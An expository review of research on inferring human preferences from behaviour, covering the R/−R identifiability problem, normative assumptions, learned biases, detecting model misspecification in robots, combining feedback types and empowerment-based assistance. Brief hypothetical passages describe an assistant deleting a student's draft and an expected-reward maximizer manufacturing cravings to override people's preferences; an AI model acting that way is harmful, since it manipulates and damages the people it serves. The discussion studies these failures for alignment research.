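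Many pairs of decision rule and reward function fit the same person's behaviour. If the behaviour fits a rational person with reward function R, it also fits an anti-rational person with reward function −R, who always chooses the worst action under −R. The two behave identically in every environment. The behaviour fits equally well with a person who has no preferences and simply carries it out.

An assistant that cannot choose between R and −R risks a large loss whatever it does. Suppose that under R the best policy is worth 10 and the worst is worth −10, and the assistant picks a policy worth 4. It loses 6 if R is right. If −R is right, its policy is worth −4 and the best is worth 10, so it loses 14. The two losses add up to 20 for every policy, so one of them is always at least 10, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result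 from a 2017 theorem about corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues.

### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

In the simplest pair of decision rule and reward function that fits a person, applying the rule to the reward function produces the person's behaviour. A slightly longer program can do this and then present the result as a decision rule that ignores rewards. An explanation in which the person has no preferences is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. The same method gives an explanation in which the person wants only to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for every action they take and 0 for every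 other action.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, because the explanation with no preferences takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function favours a reward of zero everywhere. Limiting the complexity of the decision rule favours a rule that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude these cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could still divide situations into two groups and use a different degenerate explanation for each.

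This proves that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but not that they are simpler than the right one. Even a small difference in length could determine which explanation the learner favors, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit of program. An explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. The learner might therefore still favor the right explanation if it were the shortest.

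Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would need a lot of detail about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and after thousands of years of thinking about rationality, no one has found a simple procedure for separating someone's preferences from their mistakes. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected that an earlier draft assumed this complexity without justifying it, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

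The argument still has a gap. It gives good reasons to think that the right explanation is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too, and there may be no shorter explanation that produces it. The laws of physics are also complicated, yet few people would conclude that a list of everything that has ever happened is a simpler theory of the universe. If people's behaviour comes from goals and a reusable way of pursuing them, the shortest description of the behaviour may be one that specifies both. But the shortest description of a brain might contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function, in which case simplicity would not help us find one.

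Choosing between R and −R is harder. A program that picks the action with the largest value of R describes a rational person if their reward is R, and an anti-rational person if their reward is −R. The program is the same length in both cases, so we can't use its length to decide which reward is right.

### What a modest assumption buys

In the dessert example, the learner can start with a weak assumption about how the person decides. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to the person following their preference, 4% to their going against it, and 8% each to their taking cake or fruit regardless. The person then has an 88% chance of choosing cake if they prefer cake and a 12% chance if they prefer fruit. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person choose cake raises the probability that they prefer it to 88%. Any prior that makes people more likely to follow their preferences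 than to go against them would also favour a preference for cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like this *normative assumptions*. These assumptions concern which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and the learner cannot derive them from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them will be sufficient with enough data.

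Assuming that a person is roughly rational can rule out absurd answers and still not identify the person's bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But if we assume only that the student was roughly rational, they may equally have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Most people would choose the first explanation because they know that people often underestimate how long things take.

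Assuming a specific bias is risky too. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general method in which the researcher fixes some parts of the model by assumption and learns the others from behaviour. For example, a researcher could fix the goal of a medical treatment and learn how flexibly a doctor acts or how biased the doctor's beliefs are. The researcher doesn't have to assume that the doctor is perfectly rational, but the answer depends on the assumptions. If the researcher assumes the wrong goal, the doctor's real priorities will look like biases.

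### Learning one decision rule from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer both the decision rule and the preferences if it observed the same person doing many similar tasks. They represented the decision rule as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the network until the output matches the person's behaviour, and if it already has a good network, it can adjust the rewards instead.

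They assumed that the person plans the same way in every task. That excludes some odd explanations, but an anti-rational person can be just as consistent as a rational one, so they tried two further assumptions.

One method assumes the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The learner trained the network on 7,000 of these tasks, then held the network fixed and inferred the rewards in another 1,000. The other assumes the person is close to optimal. The learner first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, used it to estimate the rewards in 8,000 tasks, and then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together.

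The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned optimally and one was short-sighted. One overestimated how reliably their moves would succeed, and another underestimated it. The last two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one foresaw the temptation and planned around it. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors.

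The table shows how well an assistant that plans with the inferred rewards would do for these people, as a share of the best possible result. Each figure is an average over six people.

| How the learner obtains the decision rule | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes they are optimal (network) | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes they are Boltzmann-rational (network) | 75% | 85% |
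| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns it, starting from optimal behaviour | 87% | 86% |
| Learns it with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Assumes they are nearly optimal (exact calculation) | 96% | 48% |

Both learned rules did better overall than a network trained on either fixed assumption. The fifth row shows the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Without known rewards or an optimal starting point, the method that adjusted everything together scored 2.6% for each of the twelve people, so the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

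The last row uses an exact planning calculation in place of a network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the rule was small compared with the loss from using a network to approximate planning. That is true for the six people without random errors. The exact calculation beat the learned rules for all of them, although it ignored the biases of five. But it did badly with most of the people who made random errors, and the learned rules did much better for them.

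More accurate networks would reduce the approximation error, as Shah and colleagues expected, but the method also needs suitable data. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic in practice but useful for building intuition. Nobody has a record of a person's true rewards in thousands of everyday situations. The assumption that people plan the same way everywhere is also strong, because someone who plans well in a board game may be bad at estimating how long a paper will take.

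### Learning a person's habits

A system that works with someone for a few minutes can't collect thousands of examples. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a system that instead starts with a range of plausible ways to behave and updates how likely each one is as it observes one person.

They describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and has taken route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A learner that is given the person's preference for a short walk and assumes Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day. Its model treats each day's error as independent, so the four days on route A don't change the prediction.

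Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to

exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward. They also weight the distribution towards people who tend to do the same thing each time they are in the same state. Better policies are still likelier, but each action the learner sees is now evidence about which policy the person has.

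Suppose the learner thinks the walker's usual route is B with 70% probability, A with 20% and C with 10%. On one morning in ten the walker strays, and is then equally likely to take either of the other two routes. Before seeing any choices, the learner gives route A a 22% chance of being taken on a given morning. This rises to 75% after one morning on route A, and to about 90% after four in a row. A learner that treats each morning as independent would stay at 22%.

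To make the method work in larger environments, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns random numbers into policies. They rewarded it for producing policies that were successful and varied. The training required a simulation of the task and its reward function, but no human data.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new method did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's play. The players stood still most of the time, and when Laidlaw and Dragan left out those moments, the Boltzmann model did better but remained behind the other two.

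They also trained robots to cooperate with each model of the player, and tested them with a simulated partner that imitated people. In all three kitchens, robots trained with the new model did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting a robot remember what its partner had done made little difference, so the improvement may have come from training with more varied partners rather than from adapting to each one.

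The learner knew the reward function in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a model that predicts people better will also infer rewards better, but they left this to future work. The walker example suggests how those inferences would change. Suppose the learner now also considers that the person may prefer A, perhaps because it is prettier. In that case, the chances of A and B being the usual route are swapped. If both preferences are equally likely at first, the odds that the person prefers A are 3.5 to 1 after four mornings on route A. They are still 3.5 to 1 after a hundred mornings, because the repetition only confirms the habit. A learner that treated each morning as independent would reach 74 to 1 after four.

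The more cautious learner is right to count a habit as little more evidence than a single decision. To find out what the person prefers, it will need other evidence, such as the route they choose in an unfamiliar town. Both learners also assume that people usually choose fairly well by their own preferences, so neither would work for someone who consistently chooses badly.

### People whose decision rule improves

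People who are still learning have no fixed decision rule to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who tries to infer the tastes of such a person, for example a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees which films the viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

One possible assumption is that the viewer has no regret in the long run. This excludes somebody who keeps choosing the genre they like least, unless they like all genres equally. It also makes the viewer's favourite easy to find, because the observer can guess that the latest choice is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total reward than the viewer loses through their own mistakes, since the guesses repeat the viewer's choices one round late.

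The observer learns almost nothing about the other genres from the same assumption. Suppose the viewer picks a thriller every time. They may value thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0, or they may like every genre equally, and either way they have no regret. Any estimate must be wrong about at least one of these two possible viewers by an amount that doesn't shrink with time. The observer therefore has no basis for a recommendation when no thrillers are available.

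A stronger assumption is that the viewer's choices gradually approach the Boltzmann rule. The observer can then learn from how often the viewer picks the less popular genres. If the viewer eventually picks thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 20%, an observer that assumes β = 1 infers that thrillers are worth 0.51 more than comedies and 0.92 more than westerns.

The viewer's early experiments distort these percentages, but the paper proves that the distortion fades if the viewer learns fast enough. If the viewer's total error about their own tastes grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the bound on the observer's average error shrinks nearly as fast as the viewer's average error. A hundred times as many choices then reduces the bound to roughly a tenth. The bound is much looser if the viewer rarely picks some of the genres.

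The extra information comes entirely from the assumption about how people make mistakes. Two viewers may produce the same record even if one stopped choosing comedies after finding something better and the other can't stand them. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the observer infers how much someone likes an option from how often they choose it, but cannot independently check that inference from the record.

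### Can a model that predicts every choice solve the problem?

Large models trained on human behaviour don't need a hand-written decision rule. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) adapted the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's decisions in psychology experiments, training it on a dataset called Psych-101. They propose the model as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares some of the mechanisms of human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that the model predicts behaviour remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about it.

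Even a perfect model of this kind would leave the main problem of preference inference unsolved. The learner would know what people do in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes. The model would also be equivalent to Christiano's lookup table, which does not identify people's mistakes.

Even a model that predicts people's choices perfectly may not show what an assistant should choose for them. Suppose people can take 1 unit now or wait three steps for a good worth 4 when it arrives. The model would accurately predict how often they take the unit, at this delay and every other, but its predictions would be the same whether people undervalue later goods by mistake or really care less about things that come later. If it is a mistake, the assistant should wait, because the good is worth its full 4. If they really care less, it should take the unit, because the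 good is worth only 0.5 to them now.

In the grid experiments by Shah and colleagues, choosing a method by how well it predicted the optimal person's moves would have meant choosing one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The researchers tested the predictions after rearranging the walls but keeping the rewards the same. The learner with no starting assumption predicted 72% of the moves, the best result of any method, but an assistant using its inferred rewards got 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted 26% of the moves, but an assistant using its inferred rewards got 98%. Individual moves are hard to predict, even for a learner that knows the goal, because several are often equally good.

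Looking inside the person's decision process might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's very confident bet. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. She makes the same choice in both cases but uses a different algorithm. The first calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, while the second reads the opponent and calls when the odds are bad.

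To use this evidence, we would have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards, the opponent and the chance of winning. This is difficult to work out in a brain. The internal workings of a model like Centaur are less direct evidence of how people decide than a brain's, because the model may predict their choices using a different algorithm.

People could also tell the learner which of their choices are mistakes. Their answers would be useful, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked again. An AI that assumes people know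 their true reward function would then pursue only money. An AI that treats the answer as a simplification would ask whether the person would still want the money if it couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them.

Leaving the question open can be dangerous if the system also influences people. Suppose an advertisement makes people crave something they would otherwise ignore. The craving may be a real preference, or the advertisement may have made them act against their preferences. Say that life without the advertisement is worth 10 either way. The system can choose a craving that is easy to satisfy, so say that life with the craving is worth 100 if it is a real preference and 9 if it isn't. Even if the system gives only a 5% chance that the craving is real, creating it has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind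 of calculation to show why a system that maximizes expected reward may choose to override people's preferences.

All of this may seem to conflict with Dragan's (2023) more hopeful view in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*. Dragan argued that better models of people will probably lead to better inferred rewards, and hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour would help after years of slow progress. The argument relies on the bound from Hong and colleagues, which requires strong log-concavity. Dragan thought that people probably come close to meeting this condition but don't quite meet it.

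The two views are compatible because the bound applies only to models that take a person's preferences as an input. It doesn't apply to a model that predicts choices from the situation alone, however accurate that model becomes.

Large datasets could still help build the kind of model Dragan has in mind. In many experiments, researchers pay participants for the points they earn, so the intended reward is known. A model could take this reward as an input and learn how people pursue it. This would apply Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method to real people. It would work to the extent that people make the same kinds of mistakes outside the laboratory, and that the payment captures what they care about during the experiment. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 may be making a mistake, or they may dislike risk. Even though the researchers know what they offered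 to pay, they would still have to choose between these explanations when training the model.

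## Can the learner notice that its model is wrong, and what can it do then?

A learner that cannot work out the right decision rule might still notice that the one it assumes is wrong, but only if some of the person's behaviour lies outside the range of its model.

### Errors that leave a trace

The delayed good, which is worth 4 on arrival and halves in value with each step of delay, shows both cases. If half the choices involve a three-step delay and half a one-step delay, a learner that ignores delay predicts that the person will take the immediate unit 45% of the time at either delay. The person takes it 62% of the time when the delay is three steps and 27% of the time when it is one step.

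The gaps between observed and predicted rates are called *residuals*. Here they are about +18 percentage points for the long delay and −18 for the short one. A hundred choices, fifty at each delay, would usually be enough to show that chance does not explain the difference. But the residuals average to zero, so a learner that checks only the overall rate will find that it matches the predicted 45%. To see the error, the learner has to split the choices by delay, which it can do only if somebody recorded the delays. Distributional preference learning can flag some unrecorded influences, though it can't identify them.

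If every choice involves a three-step delay, there is no residual to find, because a worth of 0.5 fits the choices exactly.

The clearest sign that a learner's model is wrong is a choice that the model rules out. If a robot believes that a person can take only three routes and the person takes a fourth, its model is certainly wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it revert to a safe baseline policy. Most errors about which options a person considered are harder to detect. The learner's own uncertainty does not reliably reveal them, since in their simulations a learner that assumed a smaller choice set than the person's tended to be overconfident.

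The third trace is a fall in the fitted rationality constant β. Suppose somebody tells the learner that the good is worth 4, and the learner fits β separately at each delay. With no delay, the person takes the good 95% of the time, which gives β = 1. With one step of delay, the best fit is β = 0.33. With three steps, the person usually takes what the learner considers the worse option, so the best fit is β = 0, the lowest value allowed. The person seems to become more careless as the delay grows, which hints that delay matters. β falls only because the learner can't change its estimate of the good's worth. If it could, it would keep β at 1 and infer a worth of 4, then 2, then 0.5.

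### Low rationality as low confidence

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) turned this third trace into a method for robots, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its reward function has weights for three features: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. The person may care about something else, such as keeping the coffee away from their own body.

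An ordinary Bayesian learner fixes β and infers only the weights from the person's movements, but this robot keeps a joint belief about the weights and β. It infers a high β for any set of weights that makes the person's movement look nearly optimal. If the movement looks poor under every set of weights, it infers a low β for all of them. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's *situational confidence* because it measures how well any of the robot's hypotheses explain what the person is doing.

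When its confidence β is low, the robot automatically learns less from each choice. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and the robot has to infer whether they value the first at 1 more than the second or 1 less. If they choose the first, the odds that they value it more increase by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, but only 1.1 when β is 0.1. When β is 0, the robot keeps its prior. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by considering only weight vectors of length 1.

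They tested this with twelve people who guided the arm by hand. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's model included, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the model did not include, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights. Combining all twelve demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

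People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ sets how much effort matters. Suppose the robot's only known feature is distance to the table. If someone pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.2, the sideways force adds 0.04 to the squared effort without changing the height. If the sideways force is 2 instead, it adds 4, so β̂ is a hundred times lower and the person probably wasn't trying to change the height.

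The researchers first collected pushes whose purpose they knew, so that the robot could convert each estimate β̂ into the probability that a push concerned a feature in the robot's model. The robot could then learn less from a push when that probability was low.

A study with twelve participants compared this cautious robot with an ordinary one that learned fully from every push. When participants corrected something the robots' models included, the two did about equally well. When they corrected the angle of the cup, which the models did not include, the ordinary robot wrongly changed how far it stayed from the table, while the cautious robot made significantly less of this error. Participants noticed the difference, but they didn't rate the cautious robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. We should expect these ratings, because a robot that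 ignores a correction to the cup's angle avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn which angle the person wants.

### Careless people and inadequate models

A low β can mean that the person was careless, that the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about, or that the person doesn't choose by the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the last two. It can also mistake a sensible movement for a noisy one. When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the movement, so the best demonstration by that measure would lower the cup to table height immediately. As a result, the robot was unsure of the goal when it learned from a single demonstration, although it identified the goal from all twelve together.

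The cause matters because more demonstrations average out carelessness but don't add a missing feature. Residuals can help tell the two apart. A person who is careless in general should have a similarly low β in every situation, whereas the person choosing the delayed good has a β of 1, 0.33 or 0 depending on the delay. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people may also be more careless in some situations than in others.

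The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the robot gets no warning of it. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The robot's confidence was low when the movement took a short path past the laptop, so varied demonstrations can expose the mistake.

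A robot is less likely to notice that its model is wrong when the model is more flexible, because some hypothesis is more likely to fit whatever the person does. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests giving a robot several sets of hypotheses and switching to a richer set when confidence is low. That seems sensible, but the richest set will also be the least likely to produce low confidence when it is wrong. A Boltzmann learner with unrestricted rewards can fit practically any behaviour that depends only on the current state, so it would almost never detect that its model is wrong.

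### Falling back and asking

A learner that suspects its model has several options, each with its own requirements.

| Response | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back to a safe default | A warning, and a default that really is safe | Gives up useful help when the warning is false |
| Ask targeted questions | Some idea of what might be missing | Takes the person's time |
| Combine several kinds of feedback | Kinds that go wrong in different ways | Requires more data and a model of each kind |
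| Act well under several models | A set of models that includes one close to the truth | Is too cautious when the usual model was right |
| Widen what the person can achieve | A way to measure the person's influence on events | May protect options the person wants to give up |

Falling back on a default action requires the least knowledge about what went wrong. Suppose an assistant's planned action is worth 2 to the person if its model is right and −10 if it is wrong, while the default is worth 0. The assistant should fall back whenever the probability that its model is wrong exceeds one in six. It can't get that probability from its beliefs about the person's preferences, because it formed those beliefs by assuming the model is right.

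The right default also depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when it works jointly with a person, or dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. Carrying on is risky if the person is pushing the robot away from a danger it has no feature for. That push would look as inefficient to the robot as an accidental one, so the robot can safely dismiss such pushes only if its original task is safe.

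A learner can ask questions to recover information it would lose by relying on a default. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug may carefully keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot could then wrongly infer that the distance to people doesn't matter.

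An earlier method sorts the robot's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of the questions concern the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is now about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

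In simulations, this approach beat a standard method that started from the uncorrected demonstrations by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. The largest advantage was 31%, after four questions. In a study with twelve people, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

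In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the robot's performance at first, but it declined as the robot asked more questions. If someone judges only by distance to people, their answers can't show how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. One participant raised the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the feature.

The method also depends on a correct diagnosis, which the researchers supplied in the user study. If the robot wrongly decides that the demonstrations neglected a feature, it throws away good information. The feature must also already be on the robot's list, so such questions would not help the robot that had no feature for the person's body.

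The example of the delayed good shows why a learner needs a rival explanation before it can choose the right test. A learner that has seen only three-step delays could discover its error by offering the good immediately. It would predict that the person takes the good 38% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. After ten such offers, the odds would typically be about 2,000 to 1 in favor of a model that predicts 95% over the learner's own. But under the learner's own model, an immediate offer is no more informative than another delayed one, so the learner has no reason to make an immediate offer unless it also considers a model in which delay matters.

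### Feedback with different flaws

Collecting different kinds of feedback can help a learner notice that its model is wrong, even if nobody has designed a question to test it. A person who takes the unit because the good is three steps away might still rate the good at 4 when it arrives. No single worth for the good fits both the choice and the rating, so a learner that collects both can detect that its model is missing something.

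*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts a robot that is doing badly. Each kind has its own behavioural model. Demonstrations follow the Boltzmann rule and comparisons follow Bradley-Terry. Ratings divide a noisy judgement of quality into grades, and a stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate. All four models share one reward function, and the learner looks for a distribution over rewards that explains all the feedback together. Nobody has to set the weight of each kind by hand, but the weights still depend on how much noise each kind is assumed to have.

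The researchers then broke the learner's assumptions about the simulated feedback by making comparisons and demonstrations noisier than it assumed, adding noise to the ratings, and changing how readily the supervisor stopped the robot. The table shows how much of its original performance the learner kept in two grid worlds.

| Feedback that broke the assumptions | Learner with only that kind | Learner with all four kinds |
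|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25–79% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 10–19% | 38–50% |
| Ratings | 51–72% | 100% |
| Stops | 22–35% | 90–100% |
| All four | – | 43–50% |

Combining types of feedback protected the learner well except when the demonstrations were bad. Corrupting only the demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting all the feedback, even though the learner had just one demonstration in each grid, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. If the learner assumes that a demonstrator rarely errs, a single careless demonstration can strongly affect what it infers.

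The combined learner also had more feedback in total than the others, and each figure comes from only ten runs, which varied widely. More importantly, most of these faults were extra noise that affected each kind of feedback separately, but a single flaw in a person's thinking may affect all three kinds. Someone who wrongly believes that the ground is slippery, for example, might favour overcautious routes whether they are comparing routes, correcting them or interrupting the robot. Combining the three kinds of feedback would then make a learner more confident in the same mistake.

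### Acting well under several models

If a learner can't tell which decision rule is right, it can keep several and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. Learning the rule would narrow the set, but it requires its own assumptions.

With the delayed good, waiting three steps is worth 4 if the person undervalues later goods by mistake and 0.5 if they really care less about them, while taking the unit is worth 1 either way. An assistant that maximizes the worst outcome takes the unit, because waiting might be worth only 0.5. One that minimizes the largest possible regret waits, because waiting can leave the person at most 0.5 worse off than the better choice, while taking the unit can leave them 3 worse off. One that maximizes expected value waits if the chance of a mistake is above one in seven. So even after listing the possible rules, the designer still has to choose how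 cautious the assistant should be.

The set can't include every reward function either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if it contains both a reward function and its exact opposite, every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) works out a solution to a narrower version of the problem, in which a learner watches an expert in an environment where actions have slightly different effects than in the learner's own. In an example equivalent to the paper's, a waiter on a slippery floor drops one plate in ten, despite always trying to carry them safely. A robot on a dry floor copies how often plates end up on the table and on the ground. Since it never slips, it has to drop one plate in ten on purpose. If a safe plate is worth 1 and a broken one −1, the robot earns 0.8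 per plate when it could have earned 1.

The robust learner trains as if an opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent has control 10% of the time, its moves account for all the broken plates, and the robot learns to carry every plate safely. In this example, choosing the right share of control for the opponent removes the loss completely.

Viano and colleagues also prove that the ordinary learner's loss is at most proportional to the difference between the two environments. This bound concerns a policy that copies how often the expert reaches each state, and such a policy can do well even if the inferred reward function is wrong. The bound is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny error about what actions do can ruin the inferred reward function.

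In grid-world simulations, the robust learner did better than the ordinary one when the environments differed a lot, and sometimes slightly worse when they were similar. The designer has to set the opponent's strength. If it is too low, the loss still grows with the mismatch, and if it is too high, the robot is needlessly cautious. The main comparisons used the strength that worked best, which a designer wouldn't know in advance, but a rough estimate of the mismatch gives a reasonable starting point. The method covers only errors about what actions do. Nobody has yet shown how to choose a similar set of models for the full range of human biases.

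### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant can also rely less on what it infers by giving advice, which a person can ignore if it is bad. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) presents advice as the main alternative to automation, because an assistant that makes decisions for someone needs to know their reward function.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) goes further and drops the reward function. Its assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much their actions affect what happens later. Suppose a person in a corridor is equally likely to try the left or right door. While both doors are locked, the choice makes no difference and the empowerment is zero. The assistant can raise it to one bit by unlocking both doors, so that the person's choice determines where they end up, and it doesn't need to know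 which room the person wants.

The researchers tested this in the cooking game Overcooked, using a program that imitates people as the human player. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant was the empowering one, 69 when it acted at random, and 39 when it inferred a reward function. The empowering assistant also did best in the other two kitchens. These results show how badly reward inference can go wrong, but they come from one implementation, and no real people took part.

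A theorem connects empowerment to reward. It shows that, when the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

so high empowerment guarantees some reward. The average runs over many possible reward functions, which the theorem assumes are spread evenly over all the states the person might want to reach. It also assumes that the person can reach every state and is Boltzmann-rational. The assistant can therefore work without a behavioural model, but its guarantee can't.

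The measure also depends on how the person currently behaves. Someone who always takes the left door has zero empowerment by this definition, even when both doors are open, because their action never varies. An assistant would not increase their empowerment by keeping either door unlocked.

Increasing one person's control can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moves boxes to empower its user while a bystander shares the space. In 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less control than with a reference assistant that was not trying to help the user. The assistant's objective gave it no reason to harm the bystander, but it also left out the bystander's empowerment.

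Even for a single user, more options are not always better. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. The assistant would have to know something about what the family wants to distinguish this loss of options from one they would regret.
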